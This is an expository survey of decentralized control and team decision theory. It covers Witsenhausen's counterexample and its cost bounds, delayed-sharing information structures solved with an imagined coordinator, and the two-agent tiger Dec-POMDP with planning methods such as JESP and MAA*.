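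Flat steps can also be improved. If the second controller is certain to guess 7, the first does best by moving x to (k²x + 7)/(1 + k²), which is about 96% of the way to 7. Compared with the cost of going the whole way, k²(x − 7)², stopping slightly short lowers the combined cost of moving and guessing by about 4%, because the small error in position adds less cost than the last bit of movement would. The improved steps therefore slope slightly. Lu and Li report that Wu and Verdú proved the optimal f can be taken to be strictly increasing, so a staircase with perfectly flat steps cannot be optimal.

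Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list earlier results for the benchmark.

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| Witsenhausen's two positions | 0.404253 |
| Next improvement | 0.190 |
| Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli, approximating networks, 2001 | 0.1701 |
| Lee, Lau and Ho, hierarchical search, 2001 | 0.1673132 |

Approximating networks are neural networks that represent the unknown rules. Lee, Lau and Ho searched among piecewise linear rules. Mehmetoglu and colleagues improved on these results, though the cost remained about 0.167. They used deterministic annealing, which starts from randomized rules and gradually removes the randomness so that the search is less likely to get stuck early. Lu and Li searched from many starting points and reached 0.1736, about 4% worse than Lee, Lau and Ho's result.

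A cost found by computer is an upper bound on the optimum, since the team can achieve it by using the same rules, but it doesn't rule out better ones. Witsenhausen's own computer experiments suggested that the cost has many, possibly infinitely many, stationary points, where small changes to the rules bring no first-order improvement. The linear pairs are among them. A gradient search can therefore improve a given rule, but it cannot establish that the result is optimal.

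### What the optimum must cost

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists for every positive k and every σ, but he could not identify it. He also derived a lower bound on the optimal cost by supposing that both controllers are told the size of x, so that only its sign remains unknown to the second. This extra information cannot raise the optimal cost, and it makes the problem easy to solve for each size separately, because the first controller only has to choose how far apart to place the two possible positions. Averaging the resulting minimum costs over all sizes gives the bound. For the benchmark it is about 0.02, far below the 0.167 that the searches have reached.

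*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) treats a version of the problem in which x is a finite list of numbers. It derives a lower bound on the optimal cost from sphere packing, an idea from communication theory. If the first controller moves x only slightly, the possible new positions stay so close together that the noise around neighbouring positions overlaps, and the second controller must make errors. Earlier work had shown that as the list becomes infinitely long, certain rounding strategies have a cost of at most a constant multiple of the optimum, whatever the values of k and σ. For finite lists, Grover and colleagues combine the lower bound with explicit strategies. Lu and Li say that this approximates the optimal cost to within a constant factor, uniformly over the parameters. Linear rules have no such guarantee, since their cost can exceed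 that of rounding by any factor.

Another approach replaces the continuous problem with a finite one, in which the controllers distinguish only finitely many readings and have finitely many actions. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that its approximation theorems apply to the counterexample, so policies computed for increasingly fine finite models approach the optimum. The proof uses Witsenhausen's method of rewriting dynamic teams as static ones. In practice, large finite models are hard to solve exactly.

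### Conditions for optimality

Several recent papers look for conditions that an optimal pair must satisfy. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) numerically solves equations for two nonlinear rules that neither controller can improve alone, to find the signalling levels. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, give conditions for person-by-person and global optimality and apply them to the counterexample. The person-by-person conditions can only narrow the search, since the linear pairs also satisfy them.

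Quanyan Zhu's preprint *From Optimal Transport to Optimal Quantization* (2026) studies when the linear solution is stable under small changes in the distribution of the new position. It also covers the case where the first controller may use only finitely many positions. Lu and Li note that this stability doesn't prove the linear solution is the best overall, because a very different rule might still perform better.

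Lu and Li claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If σ is at most 0.5, linear rules are optimal for every k. For larger σ they are optimal only if k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

At σ = 5, this threshold is 1.98, about ten times the benchmark's k of 0.2. As σ grows, the threshold approaches 2, so linear rules would always be optimal for k of 2 or more.

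The argument that linear rules fail below the threshold relies on signalling. With σ = 5 and k = 1, the best linear rule multiplies x by 0.9985, and the second controller guesses slightly less than the reading because large readings are partly due to noise. When x is extreme, this guess is too low by about 4% of x. The team can do better by reserving a distant position for extreme values. The first controller moves every value above some very high T to 1.03T. If T is high enough, ordinary values of x almost never produce readings there, so the second controller can recognize the signal and guess 1.03T exactly. Most values above T are only just above it, so the average cost of moving them is about 0.0009T², compared with a cost of about 0.0015T² under the linear rule.

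This improvement is extremely small because T has to be many standard deviations from zero. The threshold therefore marks where linear rules stop being exactly optimal, but at σ = 5 and k = 1 the difference is negligible. Such small improvements also limit what numerical tests can show. Lu and Li searched for rules that beat the best linear one at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found none at the 86 combinations above the threshold, and at only 39 of the 106 below it.

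For the other direction, the proof compares an arbitrary distribution of the new position with the normal distribution produced by the best linear rule. It bounds the gain in Fisher information by the cost of the extra movement. Above the threshold, this cost always exceeds the saving from the extra information. The bound uses standard tools and the paper sets out each step, so specialists can check it. The paper is a preprint, however, and the exact threshold remains a claim until others have checked the proof. The paper discloses that an AI model helped to expand the authors' arguments into detailed derivations, and it asks readers to report any problems.

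They also conclude that, for the optimal rule below the threshold, the ratio f(x)/x never settles to a limit as x grows. No rule built from finitely many straight pieces, polynomials or exponentials behaves like this, since such a rule eventually stops oscillating. If the result is right, no formula of that kind describes the optimal rule exactly in the benchmark. The result does not show how much worse a simple rule performs, and the difference may be tiny.

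The comparison of 0.3742 with 0.96 proves Witsenhausen's original claim, but the optimal pair for the benchmark is still unknown. Zhu and Başar state that nobody has a closed-form solution even for two stages, and Lu and Li expect numerical approximation to remain the most practical method in the nonlinear region.

### A longer chain

Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a chain of controllers. The first sees x exactly. Each later controller sees only a noisy reading of the position left by the previous one and has no access to earlier readings. A controller in the middle must interpret one signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar restrict every controller except the last to linear rules, and show that the best such policy can be found by tracking only the variance of the position along the chain.

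With three controllers, the benchmark values and no penalty for the intermediate position, computations find three local minima. Two are close to the linear solutions of the original problem, in which either the first or the last controller does nearly all the work. Both have a cost of 0.958. In the third, the first two controllers share the work of shrinking the number, and the cost is 0.901. The third solution is the best of the three only while σ² lies between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either end of that range the best plan changes abruptly, so a small change in the problem can require every controller to adopt a different rule.

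Those figures come from a search with many starting points and are unproven. Zhu and Başar do prove that for any fixed number of controllers, linear signalling becomes useless as σ grows. The best linear policy then performs essentially no better than leaving everything to the last controller.

The relay's advantage also disappears once nonlinear rules are allowed. The first controller can move x to 4 or −4, the second can do nothing, and the third can guess which value was chosen from the sign of the reading. The cost is about 0.365, the same as with two controllers.

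### Controllers with limited memory

Witsenhausen lists three practical sources of nonclassical information. The first is limited memory in the controller, and his example is a controller with no memory, which bases each action only on the latest measurement. The second is a large or moving system with several control stations, such as air traffic control, where messages between stations are delayed, noisy or costly. The third is communication, which always involves at least two stations with different data.

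A single controller who forgets x between the two decisions is in the same position as the two controllers in the first case. The forgetful driver might likewise go a little further to park beside one of two landmarks, a detour that would waste time if the driver had a reliable memory.

Zhu and Başar cite a related 2011 result by Lipsa and Martins about a memoryless controller acting over many steps. With enough steps, a rule with only two possible values can beat the best linear rule there too.

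## Controllers who share what they know, but late

In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the second controller never learns what the first one saw. In many systems, this information arrives late. For example, two stations that control parts of the same network might send each other all their readings with a delay of n steps. How much of the difficulty remains depends on whether the readings behind an action reach the other station before the action's effects do.

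### Removing the effect of an action

Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear policies are optimal in any team with a quadratic cost, normally distributed variables and partially nested information. Information is partially nested when any member whose observations are affected by another member's action also knows what that member knew when acting.

Suppose the two branch managers from the forecast example now act in turn. Manager 1 sees the forecast y₁ = x + v₁ and changes the order by u₁. Manager 2 then sees a reading of the demand still uncovered, r = x − u₁ + v₂, and changes the order by a further u₂. The cost is again (u₁ + u₂ − x)² + u₁² + u₂², and x, v₁ and v₂ are independent with variance 1. The team is dynamic because manager 1's order affects manager 2's reading.

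If manager 1 passes on the forecast, manager 2 can work out u₁ from the agreed policy g₁ and undo its effect on the reading:

r + g₁(y₁) = x + v₂.

The right-hand side is a second forecast, y₂, which doesn't depend on anybody's action. Manager 2 can also recover r from the two forecasts, so the calculation loses no information. The managers therefore face the same problem as a static team in which manager 1 knows y₁ and manager 2 knows both forecasts. The best policies for that team were u₁ = y₁/6 and u₂ = y₁/12 + y₂/6, at a cost of 0.583. Since y₂ = r + y₁/6, manager 2's policy in the dynamic team is u₂ = y₁/9 + r/6, which is still linear.

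In a longer chain, Ho and Chu repeat this step. They start with the members whom nobody affects, move on to those affected only by these members, and continue until no observation contains an action. Radner's theorem then applies to the whole team.

If manager 1 keeps the forecast private, manager 2 cannot tell how much of the reading is due to u₁. Manager 1 then has a reason to signal through u₁, and linear policies are no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Ho and Chu also consider a zero-sum game between two opponents, each with a perfect memory but no access to the other's readings. Linear policies are optimal there even though the information is not partially nested, which Ho and Chu attribute mainly to the absence of cooperation.

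### When information keeps pace with influence

Ho and Chu apply their result to two linear systems that affect each other, each with its own controller. Each controller knows its own readings up to the present and the other's up to one step ago. Suppose a step is a day and controller 2 acts on Monday, using its own readings up to Monday and controller 1's up to Sunday. Influence takes a day to cross between the systems, so the action can affect controller 1's readings no earlier than Tuesday. By then controller 1 has received controller 2's Monday reading and knows every reading the action was based on. The information is partially nested, so linear policies are optimal.

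With a two-day delay, controller 2's Monday reading reaches controller 1 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, controller 1 sees the effect of controller 2's Monday action but not the reading behind it, so the information structure is nonclassical.

A longer delay does no harm if actions take equally long to affect other systems. Ho and Chu add a third system that affects the first only through the second. An action in the third system takes two steps to reach the first, so the first controller can wait two steps for the third controller's information. In a chain of command, where decisions affect only those further down and information travels along the same lines, members on the same level don't need to communicate.

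### What do the controllers need to remember?

The shared record of readings and actions grows at every step, and a policy has to assign an action to every possible record. A single controller with perfect recall can replace the record with a belief, a probability for each possible state of the system. The belief contains everything in the record that matters for later decisions, and it doesn't get longer.

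Witsenhausen introduced the n-step delay pattern in 1971 and claimed, without proof, that a similar summary works for teams. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, in *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, write his claim as a formula. At time t, controller k can choose its action without loss from

its private data and P(Xₜ₋ₙ | shared record),

where Xₜ₋ₙ is the state n steps earlier. The private data are the controller's own readings and actions that are too recent to have reached the others.

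In 1978, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed that the claim is true for a delay of one step but false for longer delays. Nayyar and his co-authors work through their counterexample in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2011). Reduced to its essentials, it has two numbers, a and b, which are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. At step 1, controller 1 sees a and controller 2 sees b. The state then becomes a + b, which controller 1 also sees. At step 2, controller 2 chooses a number p, knowing only b. At step 3, a and b have become common information, and controller 1 chooses a number q. Each controller acts only once, and the cost is

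(a + b − p − q)² + q².

Controller 1 does best by covering half of what remains after controller 2's action, so q = (a + b − p)/2. Controller 1 hasn't received p yet, but can work it out from b and the agreed policy. The best policy for controller 2 is p = 1.5b, its best guess of a + b. The team's expected cost is then 0.375.

Witsenhausen's claim implies that controller 1 needs only the sum a + b from the shared record, because this sum was the state two steps earlier. But the sum does not determine p. If a and b are both 1, then p = 1.5 and the best q is 0.25. If a = 2 and b = 0, the sum is the same, but p = 0 and the best q is 1. When controller 1 may use only the sum, the best policies are p = 1.2b and q = 0.2(a + b), and the cost rises to 0.6.

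A controller therefore needs the shared record both to estimate the state and to work out what the other controller has probably done since the last shared data. Witsenhausen's summary is sufficient only for estimating the state. Under a one-step delay this doesn't matter, because all earlier actions are already in the record.

Another control theorist, Kurtaran, proposed a different summary for longer delays that adds a belief about the actions that are still private. Nayyar and colleagues accept his proof for the last step but consider it incomplete for the earlier ones. The argument requires the controllers to update the summary from its previous value and the newly shared data, and Nayyar and colleagues could not derive such an update. They could neither repair the proof nor find a case where Kurtaran's summary fails.

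Their own solution replaces the shared record with a joint belief about the latest state and everything each controller knows privately, which in the counterexample includes the value of p. The belief depends on the agreed policies as well as the data, since the same b would imply a different p under a different policy. In a second version of the result, the controllers keep Witsenhausen's belief about the state n steps earlier and add the policies from the most recent steps, with the shared data already substituted into them.

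### An imagined coordinator

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees the shared record but none of the private data. At each step, the coordinator gives every controller a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of that controller's private data. The controllers apply their prescriptions to their private data and act. Some of the data then enter the shared record, and the coordinator issues new prescriptions.

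Adding a coordinator doesn't change what the team can achieve. An ordinary policy assigns an action to each combination of shared record and private data. Fixing the shared record leaves a rule from private data to actions, which is a prescription. A coordinator can therefore reproduce any joint policy, and the controllers can reproduce any coordination strategy, so the best coordination strategy has the same expected cost as the team optimum.

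The coordinator's problem has only one decision-maker, who never forgets. It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent who acts over several steps without seeing the full state. The hidden state consists of the system's state and all the private data. At each step, the coordinator chooses a set of prescriptions and observes whatever enters the shared record. It uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the hidden state, and dynamic programming finds the best prescriptions for every belief.

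Suppose a baker knows whether tomorrow will be busy or quiet, which are equally likely. The seller doesn't know and must decide whether to hire help. A wrong decision costs 1. The baker can leave a decorated loaf on the shelf, which costs 0.3 and doesn't affect sales. The only common information is whether the loaf is there. The baker has one private bit and two actions, so the coordinator can choose among four prescriptions for the baker.

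| The baker's prescription | Expected cost of the loaf | Chance of a busy day, given the shelf | Expected cost of the seller's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave a loaf | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always leave a loaf | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Leave a loaf if busy | 0.15 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Leave a loaf if quiet | 0.15 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

If the plan is for the baker never to leave a loaf and the seller never to hire help, whatever is on the shelf, neither can improve it alone. The coordinator avoids this plan because it judges each prescription for the baker partly by its effect on the seller's decision. The coordinator treats signalling as a single agent's choice to accept a loss in exchange for information.

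If the coordinator believes that a busy day has probability p, the seller's decision has an expected cost of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The graph of this cost against p consists of two straight lines. Nayyar and colleagues show that when all quantities take finitely many values, the graph of the lowest achievable cost at any step also consists of flat pieces. The same is true in ordinary POMDPs, so the algorithms for solving them also work for the coordinator.

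An argument that considers one controller at a time can't establish this result, because the controllers can discard the details of the shared record only if they do so together. If controller 2 uses a policy that depends on every detail, controller 1 may need the same details to predict controller 2's actions. In that case, controller 1's best reply can't rely on the belief alone.

### The cost of choosing rules

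The coordinator has fewer possibilities to compare than a search through whole policies would. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives an example with two controllers who each act once. Both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 16 policies and the team has 256 joint policies. The coordinator chooses prescriptions after seeing the common bit. Each controller then has only 4 possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. Evaluating every pair for both values of the common bit takes 32 evaluations instead of 256.

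The advantage grows with the length of the shared record. With a one-step delay and one binary reading per controller per step, a controller at step 10 could have seen any of 524,288 combinations of readings. The number of policies for that step alone has more than 150,000 digits. The coordinator compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for any given belief, but it may have to do this for a great many beliefs.

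The number of prescriptions depends on how much information stays private. Under an n-step delay, each controller has n readings that the other hasn't received. A controller's own recent actions add nothing to this private information, because they follow from its readings and the earlier prescriptions. With binary readings and two actions, the numbers of prescriptions are as follows.

| Delay | Private bits | Prescriptions per controller | Pairs |
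|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 steps | 4 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |

Each extra step of delay squares the number of pairs, so the single agent that the method substitutes for the team may have billions of possible actions. An ordinary single agent with two actions has only two options at each step, however many readings it has seen.

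### Why the coordinator sends no messages

A real system doesn't need a coordinator, because each controller can work out all the prescriptions itself. At the first step there are no shared data and both controllers start from the same probabilities, so both can calculate the first pair of prescriptions. When the first shared data arrive, both controllers know the data and the prescriptions that led to them, so they calculate the same new belief and the same next pair. They repeat this at every step, exchanging only the data they would have shared anyway.

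A controller usually can't predict the other's exact action, which depends on private data, but it always knows which rule the other is applying. It couldn't always know the rule if each controller based its beliefs on everything it knew, because controllers with different data would reach different beliefs.

Both controllers must use the same model and method of calculation, including the same way of breaking ties. In the bakery, leaving a loaf on busy days is exactly as good as leaving one on quiet days. If the baker follows one convention and the seller assumes the other, the seller makes the wrong decision every time, and the total cost is 1.15 instead of 0.15.

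### Sharing less, or nothing

The 2012 paper extends the method from fixed delays to partial history sharing. Each controller has a private memory and sends some of its data, by a rule fixed in advance, to a common memory that all of them can read. The controllers might share everything once a week, share their actions but not their readings, or have delays of different lengths. Mahajan and Mannan mention earlier versions of the idea for several specific arrangements, including periodic sharing.

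When controllers share information periodically, an earlier method chooses all the prescriptions for the coming period at each exchange. Nayyar and colleagues choose them one step at a time. For example, two shop managers who pool their figures every Sunday could calculate Monday's prescriptions first and then Tuesday's. Both managers can still do all of this on Sunday, because nothing new enters the common memory until the following Sunday.

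The controllers may forget private data but must keep everything in the common memory. If they lost part of it, the coordinator would no longer have perfect recall, and its belief update would fail. A controller may keep its own earlier readings and actions in private memory, but it may not copy data there from the common memory. Otherwise the hidden state would have to include the common record and would grow at every step.

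If the controllers share all their information, nothing private remains, so a prescription is just an action and the method reduces to ordinary dynamic programming for one decision-maker. If they share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything, so its belief changes only with the prescriptions it has chosen. It loses nothing by choosing every prescription before the start, and each one is a complete policy for one step. Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge that their result about the form of the best policies is then redundant, since all policies already have that form. The dynamic program still works and also covers a single controller with finite memory, but there is no common information to divide the search into smaller problems.

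In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the two controllers have no observation in common, so the coordinator would have to choose both functions, f and g, in advance, which is the original problem.

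## The two-agent tiger problem

In the two-agent tiger problem, the agents never receive each other's data, whereas the controllers in the last section received it after a delay. Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted the problem from a standard single-agent puzzle in their 2003 paper *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, and researchers still test planning methods on it.

Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens for the tiger, and neither can talk to the other or see what the other does. The problem is a small example of a Dec-POMDP. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) defines a Dec-POMDP by the following components.

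| Ingredient | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| Agents | Two |
| States | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| Starting probabilities | One half each |
| Actions of each agent | Open left, open right, listen |
| Transition probabilities | The tiger stays put if both listen; if either opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again |
| Observations of each agent | A sound from the left or from the right |
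| Observation probabilities | If both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently; if either opens a door, both sounds are random |
| Common reward | A number for each state and pair of actions |
| Horizon | The number of steps |

The team wants the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon. Nair and colleagues use these rewards:

| What the agents do | Reward |
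|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | +20 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The agents learn only through their observations, which do not include the rewards. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the listener hears a random sound and cannot tell that the tiger may have moved. The team is dynamic because one agent's action affects what the other hears. Its information structure is nonclassical because the listener also doesn't know which sounds led its partner to open the door.

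### Three steps

In the joint policy that Oliehoek and Amato give as optimal for a horizon of three, both agents listen twice. At the third step, an agent who has heard the tiger twice on the same side opens the other door, while an agent who has heard it once on each side listens again.

An agent's two sounds are both correct with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225. They disagree with probability 0.255. Combining these probabilities for the two agents gives an average reward of 9.19 at the third step. The two rounds of listening reduce the total by 4, so the plan's average total reward is 5.19.

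If the agents could pool their four sounds before the third step, they would both open the door that most of the sounds favoured, or both listen if the sounds were evenly split. The third step would then earn 17.02 on average and the whole plan 13.02. Even if they pooled after every round, opening a door earlier would not be worthwhile. If both hear the tiger on the same side in the first round, opening the other door at once and then listening earns an average of 15.9 over the last two steps, while listening once more before deciding earns 16.5.

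The table shows where the difference of 7.82 comes from.

| What the agents have heard | Probability | Reward, acting separately | Reward, pooling | Part of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct twice | 0.522 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One correct twice, the other split | 0.368 | 9 | 20 | 4.05 |
| Both split | 0.065 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| One correct twice, the other wrong twice | 0.033 | −100 | −2 | 3.19 |
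| One wrong twice, the other split | 0.011 | −101 | −50 | 0.59 |
| Both wrong twice | 0.001 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

About half of the loss comes from cases where one agent opens the safe door while the other, which has heard conflicting sounds, keeps listening. The second agent would open the same door if it knew what its partner had heard. Most of the rest comes from a rare case in which each agent has heard the tiger twice on the same side, but the two agents have heard it on opposite sides. Each is 97% sure that its door is safe, and opening it is the best choice given what that agent knows, but together the two choices incur a penalty of 100.

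### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

A single agent could forget the individual sounds and remember only the probability that the tiger is on the left. In a team, however, an agent may need to act differently in two situations where that probability is the same.

Suppose an agent is 97% sure that the tiger is on the right. If its partner will listen, the agent should open the left door, for an expected reward of 5.7, compared with −2 for listening. If its partner is certain to open the right door, the agent should open the right door too, even though the tiger is almost certainly behind it. The expected reward is then −47.9, compared with −97.7 for listening and −100 for opening the left door.

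An agent therefore has to consider what its partner may have heard, as well as where the tiger is. Nair and colleagues show that once the partner's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a larger hidden state, made up of the tiger's position and everything the partner has heard. In the three-step plan, an agent that has heard two matching sounds assigns a 70% probability that its partner heard the same, 25.5% that the partner heard one sound from each side, and 4.4% that the partner heard the opposite side twice.

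To predict the partner's actions from these probabilities, the agent needs to know the partner's policy. Oliehoek and Amato note that the problem description doesn't include any policies, since finding them is the task. Such a belief is useful during planning for testing an assumed policy for the partner, but it doesn't give the planner a starting point.

### Counting the policies

An agent following a fixed policy can work out its own past actions from what it has heard, so the policy only has to assign an action to each sequence of sounds. Over three steps there are seven such sequences: one before the agent has heard anything, two after the first sound and four after the second. With three possible actions for each sequence, an agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million joint policies.

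A fourth step adds eight sequences, so each agent has 3¹⁵ policies, about 14 million, and the pair has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. At six steps there are about 10⁶⁰. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of sequences, which itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

### How hard the general problem is

A clever algorithm can avoid checking every policy, but for teams in general there are limits to how much this helps. The NP-hardness result of Tsitsiklis and Athans, mentioned in the first section, applies even to static teams. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1986 that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's counterexample is NP-complete, which helps explain why it had been hard to solve by numerical search. Either problem has a fast general algorithm only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

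Dec-POMDPs are harder still. Daniel Bernstein and his co-authors proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, compared with polynomial time for NP. Checking a joint policy takes longer partly because its size grows exponentially with the horizon, so even reading it takes exponential time.

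This result rules out, without any unproven assumption, a polynomial-time method that solves every Dec-POMDP. Most researchers also expect that NEXP-complete problems can't be solved in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take doubly exponential time, which is also how fast the number of policies grows. The single-agent problem is only PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory.

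Oliehoek and Amato report a proof that even finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the best value is NEXP-complete. The problem is just as hard when the agents' combined observations reveal the state exactly, as with robots that each know only their own position, so dividing the information among the agents is enough to make it hard. If the agents observe nothing, the problem becomes NP-complete, because each agent only has to choose a sequence of actions.

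All these results concern the worst case. Particular problems can be much easier, and solvers exploit this in several ways.

### Improving one agent at a time

Nair and colleagues' own method, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), applies the turn-taking of the earlier sections to multi-step policies. Each turn is a single-agent problem with the larger hidden state described above, so dynamic programming can solve it without listing all 2,187 policies.

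Suppose both agents start by listening at all three steps, which earns −6. Agent 1's best reply is to open a door at the third step if the two sounds it has heard agree. This raises the expected total to −0.28. Agent 2's best reply is to do the same, which gives the optimal total of 5.19.

A different starting plan can lead to a poor result. If both agents open the left door at every step, they lose 15 per step on average, or 45 in all. This plan is a person-by-person optimum because neither agent can do better by changing only its own actions. If one agent listens instead, the team loses an average of 46 in that step, and if it opens the right door, the team loses 100. The sounds don't help either, because the partner's actions keep moving the tiger. The plan earns 50 less than the team optimum.

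In Nair and colleagues' experiments with the standard rewards, JESP found the team optimum at horizons of two and three. They also tried a version with no penalty when both agents open the right door and the tiger is behind it. Opening the right door together at every step then earns 10 per step on average, or 20 over two steps. Always listening loses 4 over two steps, but an agent whose partner always listens can't do better, because one sound is not enough evidence to risk opening a door alone. JESP sometimes settled on a suboptimal policy, and Nair and colleagues recommend restarting it from several random policies.

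### Searching through joint policies

Multi-Agent A* (MAA*), which Daniel Szer and two co-authors introduced in 2005, is guaranteed to find the best joint policy. It builds plans forward from the first step. For each unfinished plan, it adds the expected reward of the steps already decided to an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps. It extends the plan with the highest total first and discards any plan whose total is below the value of a complete plan it has already found.

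A less optimistic estimate lets the search discard more plans. Suppose the search already has the three-step plan worth 5.19 and is considering plans in which both agents open the left door at the first step, for an expected reward of −15. If the estimate is calculated as though the agents will see the tiger from then on, the other two steps are worth 20 each. The total could then be as high as 25, so the search must keep these plans. If the estimate is calculated as though the agents will share what they hear, the last two steps are worth at most 10.8. The total then can't exceed −4.2, so the search can discard these plans. The second estimate rules out all nine possible pairs of first actions except the one in which both agents listen.

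The tree still widens very quickly. A plan that specifies the first two steps has 6,561 possible continuations at the third step, and each of those has about 43 million at the fourth. Newer versions therefore decide one action at a time, for one agent and one sequence of sounds. The third step then takes eight successive choices among three actions, and the search can abandon a poor plan after the first few. Newer versions also merge sequences that lead to the same expectations. For example, after two rounds in which both agents listened, an agent has the same expectations whether it heard "left, then right" or "right, then left".

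### Planning over everything the agents might have heard

A third approach treats planning as a single-agent problem. The planner is the imagined coordinator from the last section, for the case where the agents share no data. It tracks a probability for each combination of the tiger's position and the sounds each agent has heard so far.

This distribution contains everything about the earlier rules that matters for the later ones. Using it saves work because different rules can lead to the same distribution. In the tiger problem, the nine pairs of first actions lead to only two distributions. If both agents listen, the sounds they hear carry information about the tiger's location. After any of the other eight pairs, the tiger is behind a random door and the sounds are random, so the planner can keep the one with the best immediate reward and discard the rest.

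As with the coordinator's other problems, single-agent algorithms also work here, but the distribution becomes very large. After nine rounds of listening, each agent could have heard any of 512 sequences of sounds, and the tiger could be in either of two positions, so the distribution covers 524,288 combinations. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth as a major bottleneck in problems where agents can observe thousands of different things.

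### Longer horizons and occasional communication

Agents who restart the three-step plan every three steps earn 5.19 each time, or 15.572 over nine steps. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) reports the same figure as the nine-step optimum. (Its appendix gives the accuracy of hearing as 0.75, but 15.572 fits the usual 0.85.) At ten steps the optimum falls to 15.18, because the agents have to act at every step and even listening has a negative reward.

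Al-Husseini and colleagues computed these values with an exact descendant of MAA* that they consider the state of the art. It took 6 seconds for nine steps and 271 seconds for ten, on a problem with only two states. They also studied a version of the tiger problem in which, whenever both agents listen, there is a 75% chance that they share everything they have done and heard. Over ten steps, this raises the best achievable value from 15.18 to 34.72, compared with 60.51 under full communication.

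The partly connected version was also easier to solve, taking less than a second. When the agents share their histories, a single belief about the tiger can replace the separate sequences of sounds. But the new model is still NEXP-complete in the worst case.

The benefit of occasional communication depends on when the agents can communicate and what they need to know. In one test, two firefighters who exchange information only when they choose the same house do no better than if they never communicated. In another, an aircraft and a boat must pick up a patient together and take the patient to a hospital. They can communicate at certain points where one has arrived and the other has not. Over seven steps, their reward is 3.27 without communication, 6.36 with this limited communication and 6.62 with full communication.

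### Larger problems

Many practical problems have far more states than the tiger problem, so planners usually give up the guarantee of finding the best joint policy. You et al. consider teams in which only the starting state is uncertain, and each joint action then has one possible outcome and produces one possible observation for each agent. The tiger problem is outside this class because the agents sometimes mishear. The method improves one agent's policy at a time, as in JESP. You et al. prove that finding each agent's best reply is a single-agent problem of the same deterministic form, for which fast methods exist. Their test problems can have millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, but the method guarantees only a person-by-person optimum.

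Agents can also learn their policies by trial and error. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this on the inspection and repair of four-component systems, which were small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. When all four components had to work, the learned policies were on average 0.3% worse than the central plan. When one working component was enough, they were on average 10.3% worse, or 6.3% worse with the best algorithm. When components can back each other up, whether a repair is worthwhile depends much more on what the other agents are doing.

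These percentages combine any loss from missing information with any loss from failing to learn the best way to use the information agents have. In the three-step tiger problem, the loss of 7.82 comes entirely from missing information, so better learning could not reduce it.

### Agents with a fixed memory

So far, each agent could remember every sound it had heard. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, instead give each agent a memory that holds one of a few values. At each step, the agent sees its latest observation and the stored value, then chooses an action and a new value to store. The rule for making these choices may differ from step to step, so the agent doesn't need to use its memory to count the steps.

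Over 100 steps of the tiger problem, the policies they found earned 120.3 with two memory values and 152.0 with four. Methods that let policies depend on longer histories earn about 170.9. Two values are enough to repeat the three-step plan, since an agent only has to remember the first sound until it has heard the second. Repeating the plan 33 times and then listening once more would earn 169.3. Most of the shortfall with two values therefore comes from the search, which missed a better two-value policy, rather than from the memory limit.

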